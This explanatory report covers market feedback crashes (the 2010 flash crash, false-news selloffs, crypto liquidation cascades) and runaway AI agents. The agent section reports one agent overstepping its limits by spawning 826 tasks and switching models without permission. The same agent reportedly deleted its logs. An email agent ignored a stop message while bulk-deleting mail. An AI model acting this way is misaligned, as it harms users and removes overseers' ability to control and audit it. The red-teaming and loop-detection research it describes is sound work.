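Knight's losses came from one faulty program, but a market can also crash while every program follows its rules, because the programs all react to the same prices and each one's trades change those prices for the others. The best-studied example is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. A flash crash is a steep fall in price that happens and largely reverses within minutes or hours. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained almost all of them in the next fifteen minutes, and no news could explain either move.

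An exchange's *order book* is its list of waiting offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. *Liquidity* is the amount people can trade without moving the price much. A *market maker* is a trader who offers to buy and to sell at the same time, hoping to earn the small difference between the two prices.

Suppose buyers have placed orders for 100 shares at $10.00, another 100 at $9.99, and so on down in one-cent steps. Someone who sells 300 shares fills the top three orders and pushes the price to $9.98. If the buyers halve all their orders first, the same sale pushes the price to $9.95. Buyers who cut their orders because the price is falling therefore make it fall faster.

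### A sale that paced itself by volume

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint 2010 report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The report centers on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

| New York time | What happened |
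|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall began |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, and the exchange paused E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sold for one cent |
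| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back at its earlier price |

The fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This probably looked cautious, but a seller who accounts for only 9% of trading can still overwhelm the buyers, because high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. Some of the program's contracts went to high-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They quickly sold the contracts on, often to each other, which the staff report compared to passing a hot potato. In one 14-second period, according to the report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

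Every resale counted as volume, so it allowed the fund's program to sell more in the next minute. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) described this link between hot-potato trading and the program's pace. To calculate the gain of this feedback loop, suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, those trades add *hs* to the volume, and the program sells an extra 0.09 × *hs* contracts in the next. The loop gain is therefore 0.09*h*. The table assumes that everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does.

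| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | about 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.45 | about 3,300 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit |

The program would have been safer if it had also stopped selling below a certain price, or spread its sales over at least several hours. Either rule would have limited the loop, no matter how often the contracts changed hands.

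### How the buyers disappeared

The falling price created a second feedback loop. As it fell, some traders stopped buying, so each new sale pushed the price down more. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders were worth about $57 million, less than 1% of what had been available at the start of the day, while the fund's program still had more than $2 billion to sell.

On 6 May, the fall spread from Chicago, where the E-mini trades, to the stock exchanges through traders who profit from price differences between markets. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it represents, they bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500's shares and trades like a share. These trades normally keep prices in line, but that day they also moved the selling to the stock exchanges.

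Kirilenko and colleagues examined what the fastest traders did. Their records covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 in all. From the first three days, they picked out accounts that bought and sold constantly without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. An account's behavior during the crash on 6 May therefore couldn't affect its group.

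The 16 accounts did about 34% of the trading on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund was selling 75,000, so these traders could pass its contracts along but could not absorb them.

During the fall, the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price in much the same way as on the three previous days, while the market makers' pattern changed. The high-frequency traders' consistency is evidence against the idea that they suddenly switched strategy and caused the crash, but their usual strategy may still have made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Buyers would hardly have noticed a sale of that size on a calm day, but it was almost twice as large as all the buy orders left at the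 pause.

The study covers completed trades but not cancelled orders, so it can't show directly who withdrew. It also isn't independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors, and the staff report drew on an early version of their paper.

### Did the fund's program cause the crash?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the fund's orders on the day the staff report came out. It said that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that the fund did more than half of its selling while the price was rising. ai-CIO reported that Nanex, a market data company, reached a similar conclusion from trading records that Waddell & Reed gave it.

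The staff report's numbers support part of this. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13.5 minutes before the pause, or 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 afterwards. CME Group said the whole sale took about 20 minutes, so the program must have sold roughly 6,000 contracts a minute during the recovery, more than twice its earlier pace. The price rose after the pause, although it should have fallen faster if only the speed of the program's selling had mattered.

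The program's rule may explain why its share of trading was less than 5% when its target was 9%. The rule used the previous minute's volume, so the program's sales lagged whenever trading sped up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume was only 4.5% of the new. The feedback loop between volume and the program's sales was real, but it was probably not the main cause of the steepest part of the fall.

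A calculation in Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) also suggests that the sale wasn't enough by itself. They used about 400,000 institutional orders to estimate how far a sale of a given size normally moves a price, and adjusted for how quickly different markets trade. Their formula predicts that the fund's sale would lower the market by 0.61%. The actual fall was 5.12%, more than eight times as large. They think the speed of the sale, which the formula ignores, may have widened the gap. The common rule of thumb that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1% predicts a fall of only 0.03%.

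INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen, emphasizes the links between markets. It summarizes his research with Albert Menkveld. They found that prices for the same shares drifted apart on different exchanges before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. With the markets disconnected, sellers could reach only some of the buyers. At one point, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at such prices, and call it a victim of the crash. The fund could have been a contributor as well, because a program that ignored price would keep selling however low the price fell.

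### The spoofer in London

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. It accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders you intend to cancel, to make other traders think many people want to buy or sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could buy from them. On 6 May 2010 it changed them more than 81,000 times, and they made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book.

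Sarao admitted all this and pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. But according to the court order, his actions only contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the crash. His program's orders were also gone by 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash. They used order records timed to the millisecond to test whether large numbers of orders far from the current price normally predict where the price goes next, and found almost no relationship. They concluded, in line with the staff report, that a nervous market and the fund's way of selling were enough to explain the crash. They couldn't rule out that some programs were looking for just the imbalance Sarao had created and left the market because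 of it, since nobody outside the firms knows the programs' rules.

Hardly anyone disputes that buy orders had become scarce or that the fund sold a very large number of contracts. People disagree about how much the sale, the spoofing and the broken links between markets each contributed. The evidence that spoofing was decisive is the weakest of the three. The case against the fund's program is stronger, but it depends on how few buyers were left when it sold.

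### The five-second pause

A stop order becomes a sale when the price falls to a level the trader has chosen. That sale can push the price down to the next trader's level, and so on in a chain. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, CME's software pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

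CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the rise in price. The fund's program was now selling faster, but more people were willing to buy.

Aldrich and colleagues suggested that prices may instead have recovered because the system began to label late trade reports. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the crash began, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders who had left because they didn't trust the data may then have come back. But heavy trading could also have caused the delays, and the researchers called their idea preliminary. They noted that the pause might have been necessary for the data to be corrected. The pause and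 the labeling were so close together that we can't tell from a single crash which mattered more.

The pause applied only to E-minis, and some shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop orders, which turned into sales when few people were buying. Some market makers had left only *stub quotes* in the book, placeholder offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept. As a result, shares in Accenture sold for as little as a cent, and shares in Apple for almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

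### One false story, many readers

On 6 May the shared input was the price, and in two other well-known cases it was a false news report. Suppose 100 programs each have a 1% chance of misreading a headline and selling. If their mistakes are independent, one program sells on average, and the chance that ten or more sell is less than one in ten million. But if the headline is false and all the programs treat it as true, all 100 sell.

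In September 2008, an old newspaper article set off a crash in United Airlines' shares. The *Chicago Tribune* had reported in 2002 that the airline was going bankrupt, and the article was still on the website of its sister newspaper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. On the evening of Saturday 6 September, a link to it appeared in the site's list of popular business stories. Google's news software found the link and indexed the article, according to Google's account in Out-Law News (2008). The article had no date, so Google gave it the current one, The Register (2008) reported.

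On Monday a reporter at a Florida research firm searched for recent bankruptcies, found the article and mistook it for current news. The firm's headline that United had filed for bankruptcy to cut costs appeared on Bloomberg terminals, which many traders watch. The share price fell from about $12 to $3 as 15 million shares were traded.

The shares fell by as much as 76% in a few minutes before Nasdaq stopped trading in them, according to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009). The price rebounded once people knew the story was false, but it still ended the day down 11.2%. People who sold at $3 gave up shares that were worth almost $11 by the close. A later post on Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's research blog, concluded that markets may need as long as a week to process such an error fully.

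The case was only partly automated, because a person chose the old story and passed it on after Google's software made it look new. The research firm and the *Tribune*'s parent company disagreed about who should have noticed that the story was old. Schaper reported for NPR that the firm insisted the article had carried a September 2008 date, while a *Tribune* spokesman said its content was clearly about 2002. Nobody has shown how much of the selling came from programs rather than from people reading the headline.

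The second case began on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The Dow fell by about 1% within roughly two minutes and recovered within a few more. INSEAD Knowledge lists the drop among the notable flash crashes. By then some trading programs were reading social media. A program that looks for words such as "explosion" from a trusted account can sell before anyone has checked whether the report is true.

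United's shares fell by a far greater percentage than the market did after the AP post, but United was only one company. The AP post was also easier to disprove because reporters were already at the White House, whereas anyone who doubted the United headline had to find out where it had come from.

Checking a second source would have helped in both cases, as long as it was independent of the first. If five news services had copied United's headline from Bloomberg, a program that required five reports would still have sold.

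### Forced selling in October 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, some selling is forced. Many traders use *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader who deposits $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin, so a 10% fall in bitcoin's price would wipe out the deposit. To avoid being left with a loss, the exchange uses software that closes the position earlier, by selling once the deposit drops below a required minimum. Traders call this a liquidation.

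The sale lowers the price further, which can bring the next trader's deposit below the minimum. The loop gain depends on how much each sale moves the price and how many positions are close to the limit. Suppose selling $100 million lowers the price by 0.5%, and every 1% fall forces exchanges to close another $150 million of positions. The first $100 million then forces another $75 million of sales, so the gain is 0.75 and sales over all rounds total $400 million. If half the buyers leave, the same sale lowers the price by 1% and the gain doubles to 1.5. The selling then grows with every round until the exchanges run out of positions to close or the buyers come back.

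Sometimes the price falls so quickly that the exchange can't close a losing position before the trader's deposit runs out. As a last resort, the exchange uses *auto-deleveraging*, which closes losing positions against those of traders who bet on a fall. This step doesn't push the price down, because nothing has to be sold through the order book. But the winning traders lose positions they wanted to keep, and those who were using them to protect coins held elsewhere may then sell the coins.

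This happened on 10 October 2025, after sudden news about US tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC. About 26 minutes later, Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures, began closing winning positions on a large scale, most intensively between 21:16 and 21:21. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that the exchange closed $2.047 billion of positions this way over the whole day.

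*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports $2.1 billion of liquidations on Hyperliquid in 12 minutes, which left $304.5 million of losses that the losing traders' deposits didn't cover. The exchange's rules for covering this shortfall cost winning traders $704.6 million. That is 2.3 times the amount needed, although the paper describes it as eight times.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* estimates how many further forced sales each forced sale caused in the October cascade. This number is the loop gain, and it was below 1, so the forced sales would have died out on their own. They could still have multiplied the original shock several times over, as a gain of 0.75 or 0.9 would. The researchers could measure the gain for only this one of the study's seven cascades, because the necessary records begin in May 2025.

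It's less clear whether anyone could have seen the cascade coming. *Slippage-at-Risk* argues that it was a predictable result of thin order books, which traders could have observed in advance. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested a different warning sign in bitcoin futures before the same seven cascades, from May 2022 to October 2025. Other systems close to a tipping point recover more slowly from small disturbances. In a market, this should make each price change resemble the one before it more closely. The sign appeared before five of the cascades, but not before those of February and October 2025. Both of those followed sudden news about tariffs, which a market's earlier behavior can't reveal, but so did the April 2025 cascade, and the sign appeared before that one. Thin order books might be a better signal, though *Slippage-at-Risk* made its argument after the event, which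 is weaker evidence than a forecast.

Most of the detailed findings come from Hyperliquid because anyone can read its records. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that there had been little formal research on whether these exchanges can withstand stress. Binance also closed winning positions that day, but *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check each decision there. Binance has also stopped publishing its detailed liquidation data, so *Where does the criticality live?* had to infer forced sales from their effects, such as a drop in the number of open contracts. In August 2026, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* still described October 2025 as the record.

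## What have runaway AI agents done, and why did they not stop?

Knight's Power Peg kept trading because it no longer received the count of shares it had bought. AI agents also keep running after a task has finished or failed, but usually for a different reason. A language model chooses each step, and in some agents only the model can end the work.

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a program that works in a loop with the model and turns its text into actions.

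1. The program sends the model the *context*, which contains the task, any instructions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a web search or a command that deletes an email.
3. If the model requested a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and goes back to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

AI companies measure text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Grok normally wrote one reply per mention, but the agents described here could repeat the loop hundreds or thousands of times after a single request.

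### Incidents reported in 2026

| Agent | What set it off | What it acted through | Scale | What stopped it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agent with access to iMessage | Unclear | Its owner's messaging account | Over 500 messages | Unclear | Owner's account to a news agency |
| Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent | Lost an instruction to wait | Her email account | Emails deleted in bulk | Yue, at her computer | Her own posts |
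| Accounting agent at a financial company | A corrupted null value | Paid APIs and billing databases | Over 15,000 calls, about $50,000 | Unclear | Blog post, third-hand |
| Codex agent checking an interface | An ordinary request | A tool for starting further tasks | 826 tasks, an estimated $78,000 | Unclear | News article, second-hand |
| Codex agents making images | Possibly a restart loop | OpenAI's API | About 25,660 calls, no images | Probably the user's allowance running out | User's analysis of the logs |

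Two of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps, files and other services. In the first case, which Bloomberg reported in February, a software engineer gave OpenClaw access to Apple's iMessage, and the agent sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other contacts. People who receive such messages see the owner's name and have no reason to suspect that a program sent them. The agent may have made the same mistake as Tay, because an agent that shares its owner's account could take its own messages for new ones from the owner and answer them, but this is only a guess.

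The accounting agent cost far more, but the account given here is indirect. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relied on Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security firm. The agent was sorting out discrepancies in a financial company's accounts when it came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write to the company's billing databases.

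These figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 a call, so the agent was probably doing more than repeating one short request. At $10 per million tokens, $3.30 would pay for 330,000 tokens, about as much text as two or three novels. A model could hardly read that much four times a second if it made one call after another. The agent probably ran many calls at once, or some of the calls went to other expensive services.

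The largest reported bill came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex on 10 July to check the interface of part of a product. Codex started 826 tasks from this one prompt, switched to a more powerful model without asking, and moved on to login systems, audits and release work. The user had no spending cap, and no alert went off.

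The $78,000 figure is a shaky estimate. A single group of 104 tasks registered about 147.9 billion tokens on the user's computer. Even if that group accounted for the whole $78,000, the price would be about 53 cents per million tokens, far less than AI companies usually charge for new text on leading models. Most of the tokens were probably text that the model had already read, which companies store and charge less for. The counters may also have recorded some text twice. It's unclear whether OpenAI charged the user this amount. Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its logs, but this is hard to confirm without the logs.

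A cheaper Codex failure is better documented because the affected user analyzed the logs and published the analysis on OpenAI's forum in the post *GPT-5.6*. The user's sessions made about 25,660 calls on 29 and 30 July and used up a whole allowance in roughly 16 hours without producing an image. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours. The user concluded that Codex had been stuck in a restart loop and asked OpenAI's engineers about it. The analysis contains at least one error. It says the session started every 5.5 minutes, but 76 starts in 29.3 hours is one every 23 minutes. This doesn't affect the main finding that Codex made thousands of calls without a result.

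### The model decides when the work is over

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example of the problem in the open-source project Bisheng. Bisheng's program calls the model again whenever the model's last reply included a tool call. If the model keeps calling web search, the loop continues and the context keeps growing. The loop would end only if the model replied without a tool call, because the code has no *bound*, a fixed limit on steps, time or money that ends a loop whatever the model does.

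Most of the time a model does stop. But it reads nearly the same context at each step, so whatever led it to try again at one step is still there at the next. If the steps were independent, with a 20% chance of finishing at each, the model would go past 100 steps only about once in five billion tasks. Because they aren't, a task that is impossible, or that looks unfinished to the model, can continue for as long as the program allows.

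Sometimes the program restarts a model that has stopped. By default, OpenClaw prompts its agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos*. This helps an assistant notice new email, but a task left on the checklist by mistake comes up 48 times a day.

Codex has a "goal mode" that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, according to Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*. The model may have nothing to do but wait, perhaps for a long test to finish, yet goal mode requires it to keep checking to show that it is waiting. Only one of the available models has a tool for pausing. In Relux Works' archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all the tokens the models read.

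An agent can also keep going because it widens its task. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the rates were low. The Codex agent that started 826 tasks seems to have done this on a large scale. Each new piece of work gave it more to check, so the job had no natural end.

### Errors that nobody sees

The most common fault that Hou and colleagues found was a program that retries without limit. One example comes from an open-source project called LiteRAG. It asks a model for a plan and converts the reply into a form that the rest of the program can use. A simplified version looks like this:

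```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        try:
            plan = convert(ask_model(request))
            success = True
        except ConversionError:
            pass
    if not acceptable(plan):
        success = False
```

The program starts with `success` set to false, so it enters both loops and requests a plan from the model. If the reply is in the wrong format, the conversion fails and the program jumps to `except`. The `pass` statement there does nothing, so the program discards the error and sends the request again. If the format is right, `success` becomes true and the inner loop ends. The program then checks the plan. If the plan fails this check, the program sets `success` back to false and the outer loop begins again.

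The program doesn't count its attempts or limit its running time or spending. That rarely matters while the model mostly gives usable replies. But if an update makes the model begin every reply with a friendly sentence that the program can't convert, every attempt fails. At one call every five seconds, the program then makes 17,280 calls a day and never reports an error. A limit of five attempts would stop this loop within half a minute, and would have made almost no difference before the update.

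Some programs try to help the model correct itself. NVIDIA published a virtual assistant as an example for developers. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the context and calls the model again. There is still no limit on the number of attempts, and each failure makes the context longer.

The accounting agent's code isn't public, so it's unclear whether it had this type of loop. According to Churchill, the agent treated a failed tool as a reason to try harder, when it should have stopped and asked a person. A conventional program that gets stuck repeats the same request, which is fairly easy to detect. A stuck model can change the format, then the tool, then how it describes the record, so a check for identical requests might miss the problem.

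Error counts may not show the problem either. When the accounting agent asked its model for another idea, the call could succeed even though the task was failing. The user whose Codex sessions produced no images found no login, quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors in the logs. An engineer watching for failed requests would have seen nothing unusual, because the sign of trouble was that no work was being finished.

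### Why each pass costs more

Every pass adds to the context, and the model reads the whole context again on the next pass. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens and each pass adds 1,000. After *N* passes, the model has read

10,000 × *N* + 1,000 × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens.

The second term grows with the square of the number of passes, like the headers of ARMM's messages on Usenet. The table uses a price of $5 per million tokens and excludes discounts for text the model has already processed.

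| Passes | Tokens read in the last pass | Tokens read in total | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,000 | 145,000 | $0.73 |
| 50 | 59,000 | 1.7 million | $8.63 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 6.0 million | $30 |
| 190 | 199,000 | 19.9 million | $99 |

The last 90 passes cost more than twice as much as the first 100. Discounts reduce the bill considerably but don't change this pattern. In the Codex image case, the user counted about 9.31 billion tokens and at first called them "billed tokens", but withdrew the label because 97.9% of them were earlier text that the models had reread.

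Waiting can use a lot of tokens for the same reason. Relux Works found that each check in goal mode reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the context holds 300,000 tokens and the model checks every ten seconds, an hour of waiting uses 108 million tokens, even if every check has the same result.

Agents that start other agents, or *subagents*, multiply the cost again. If an agent starts nine subagents and each subagent starts nine more, there are 819 subagents after three levels. A limit of one level would keep the number to nine. Cross doesn't explain how the 826 Codex tasks were related, but notes that nothing limited the number of levels.

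Codex subagents can also inherit the parent's conversation. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another post on OpenAI's forum, compares two similar jobs. The job that started 360 subagents from a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance as the one that started 352 from a new conversation. If each of 826 subagents inherited 200,000 tokens, together they would read 165 million tokens before doing any work.

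Simple tasks don't always go to cheap models. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, found that the Codex tool for starting subagents had no setting for the model. In the most expensive mode, every subagent ran at the top price, even for work a smaller model could have handled. Vaughan also cites a bug report in which the model started new Codex sessions from the command line instead of using this tool. A limit on the number of subagents would probably not have counted these sessions.

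High token use doesn't prove that an agent is out of control. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a prompt that kept Anthropic's coding agent working for 23 hours. The agent's 22 long-lived subagents used about two-thirds of the tokens. A large job and a runaway agent can produce similar bills, so it is hard to choose a spending cap that stops only the runaway.

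### Instructions that disappear

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the context nears that limit, most agent programs replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary has to leave things out, and it may omit an instruction the owner still expects the agent to follow.

Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems behave as people intend, lost emails in February while using an OpenClaw agent. She had asked it to suggest messages to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger. By her account, the loss happened in four steps.

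1. Yue's instruction to wait was near the beginning of the context.
2. The agent read so many emails that the context approached its limit.
3. OpenClaw compressed the context, and the summary left out the instruction.
4. The agent still had the task of clearing out the inbox, but no longer had the rule about waiting, so it began deleting messages in bulk.

She messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it. Such a message is only more text in the model's input, which the model may not act on, while shutting down the program works however the model responds.

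Yue's posts are first-hand evidence of the deletion and of her attempts to stop it, but weaker evidence of the cause, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. Her explanation does fit the difference between the two inboxes, since only the large one triggered compression.

The risk increases with each compression. If a summary keeps a given instruction 95% of the time, the instruction has about an even chance of surviving 14 compressions. Once the instruction is lost, later summaries can't restore it. The Codex user's logs recorded 399 compressions on 29 July, and several sessions had 13 or 14 within one minute. The user took the rapid compressions as a sign that the program couldn't keep a stable context, though the post doesn't show that any instructions were lost.

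OpenClaw has two features that can keep an instruction from being lost when the context is compressed, according to Shapira and colleagues. It adds several files to the context on every turn, so a rule saved in one of them should survive compression, while a rule typed into a chat may not. Before compressing, it also prompts the agent to save anything important, but this protects a rule only if the model recognizes it as important. The agent can edit the files, including its own operating instructions.

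A model may still fail to follow a rule written in a file. If the program had let the agent read and label Yue's email but not delete it, a lost instruction would have done little harm. The accounting agent also had more access than it needed. Churchill argues that it needed only to read the accounts and propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

### Looking for loops in 6,549 projects

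Hou and colleagues wanted to find agents that could run away before any did. They collected 6,549 public projects written in the programming language Python with any of eight popular *frameworks* (ready-made packages for building agents), leaving out tutorials and isolated examples. Then they built a scanner that examines code without running it.

1. The scanner translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tools, growing records and limits.
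2. It maps how these parts lead to one another. This includes connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, such as one agent handing a task to another.
3. It searches the map for loops that repeatedly reach an expensive action or a growing record. It discards those that already have an effective bound.
4. An AI model removes candidates that look harmless.
5. Two researchers read the code for each remaining case.

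Step 3 left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and step 4 reduced them to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the 68, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14.

The frameworks already have settings for such limits, but developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report, another reviews it, and the program starts again whenever the reviewer rejects the draft. Limiting the writer to ten steps limits the length of each attempt but not the number of attempts, so the program runs forever if the reviewer never approves a draft. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a working limit, but in a place where the scanner didn't recognize it.

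The researchers confirmed 92% of the flagged cases. This share of correct alarms is the scanner's *precision*, and it doesn't measure how many loops the scanner missed. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues ran two other AI-based methods on the 264 projects, checked the extra alarms by hand, and found seven more genuine faults. The scanner had found 68 of the 75 known cases, so it caught at most 91% of all cases, and the true share may be much lower. Neither of the other methods searched the remaining 6,285 projects, where the scanner had found no candidates.

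The results also vary a little from run to run, because the AI model in step 4 doesn't always make the same choices. In two repeat runs on the same candidates, the scanner kept 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases instead of all 68.

The study's figure of 0.7%, or 47 out of 6,549, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all agents that can run away. The study covers public Python projects, and companies keep much of their code private. A fault in the code also doesn't mean that anyone has suffered from it. Hou and colleagues judged from reading the code that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills, but some of the loops may never have run more than a few times.

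The scan would also miss some types of runaway. It excludes agents that merely make no progress, if their code has no visible fault. It would miss a case like Yue's, because her agent could have had a sensible limit on its steps and still deleted hundreds of emails before reaching it.

### Two agents that kept talking for nine days

Shapira and colleagues set out to cause a loop in a running system and observed one. They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to find weaknesses in the agents, including ways to make them waste resources.

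In one test, the researchers told two agents to relay each other's messages. Each agent answered whatever the other sent, like the out-of-office reply and the help desk, so the loop gain was 1. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

Over that time the agents used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 300 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, the conversation would have cost 60 cents. The 23-hour job that rulestack described used tokens fast enough to get through 60,000 in less than a second and a half. An owner would be unlikely to notice a 60-cent charge, which may be one reason such a slow loop can last. The loop also takes up space in a chat and could become more expensive if the agents started using paid tools.

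The test shows that two working agents can get caught in this loop without either ending it. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers gave the instruction that caused it. An owner might give two agents open-ended instructions, such as "always answer your colleague's questions", without realizing that they form a loop. Nobody has measured how often owners do this.

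In other respects, the agents in this study were not very persistent, and they stopped too early more often than they failed to stop. They often got stuck setting up software and needed human help. Even when their owners told them to act independently, they usually asked for more detailed instructions. Bugs in OpenClaw kept some scheduled tasks from running, which may partly explain the lack of persistence, but the researchers saw little change after an update.

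### How common are these incidents?

The reported cases don't show how often agents run away, because nobody has published how many were running or how many ran away. The number running is probably large, since Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, within its first weeks. Even a very low rate could therefore produce frequent incidents. If people started ten million agent sessions a day and one in a million ran away, there would be ten runaways a day.

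The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A $50,000 bill or a deleted inbox makes a better story than a loop that wastes 60 cents, so published incidents probably exaggerate the usual cost of a runaway. But companies may keep quiet about expensive mistakes, as the unnamed financial company did, so some costly incidents are probably missing too.

Statements from AI companies provide a little evidence of how often such incidents happen. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. He said the model sometimes tried to use the setting for a user's home folder to create a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off its protections. One wrong command was enough to delete the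 files, with no loop involved. The count leaves out any users who didn't report a deletion, and Sottiaux gave no number of sessions to compare it with.

OpenAI and other companies that run these models could produce a better estimate from their own records. They could count the sessions with more than 1,000 calls, then check a random sample to see how many finished the job the user requested. This would miss agents that do damage in a few steps, such as one that deletes a folder, but it would separate long, useful jobs from cases like the 25,660 calls that produced no images.

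## Could AI trading agents crash a market?

A runaway agent does damage by acting repeatedly, but AI agents could damage a stock market even if each acts only once, provided that enough of them sell the same stock within a few minutes. So far, the evidence comes from simulations. The most detailed is in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which recorded how three language models traded and then had hundreds of simulated agents trade the same way in one market.

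### Three models and 300 shares

The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, Google's gemini-3.5-flash and deepseek-v4-flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek from here on). Each model held 300 shares and had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. It answered three times in each of 108 situations, which covered every combination of:

- nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%
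- shares it had just bought, or shares on which it had already lost 3%
- three large US companies
- no headline, or an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after steep falls if it was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

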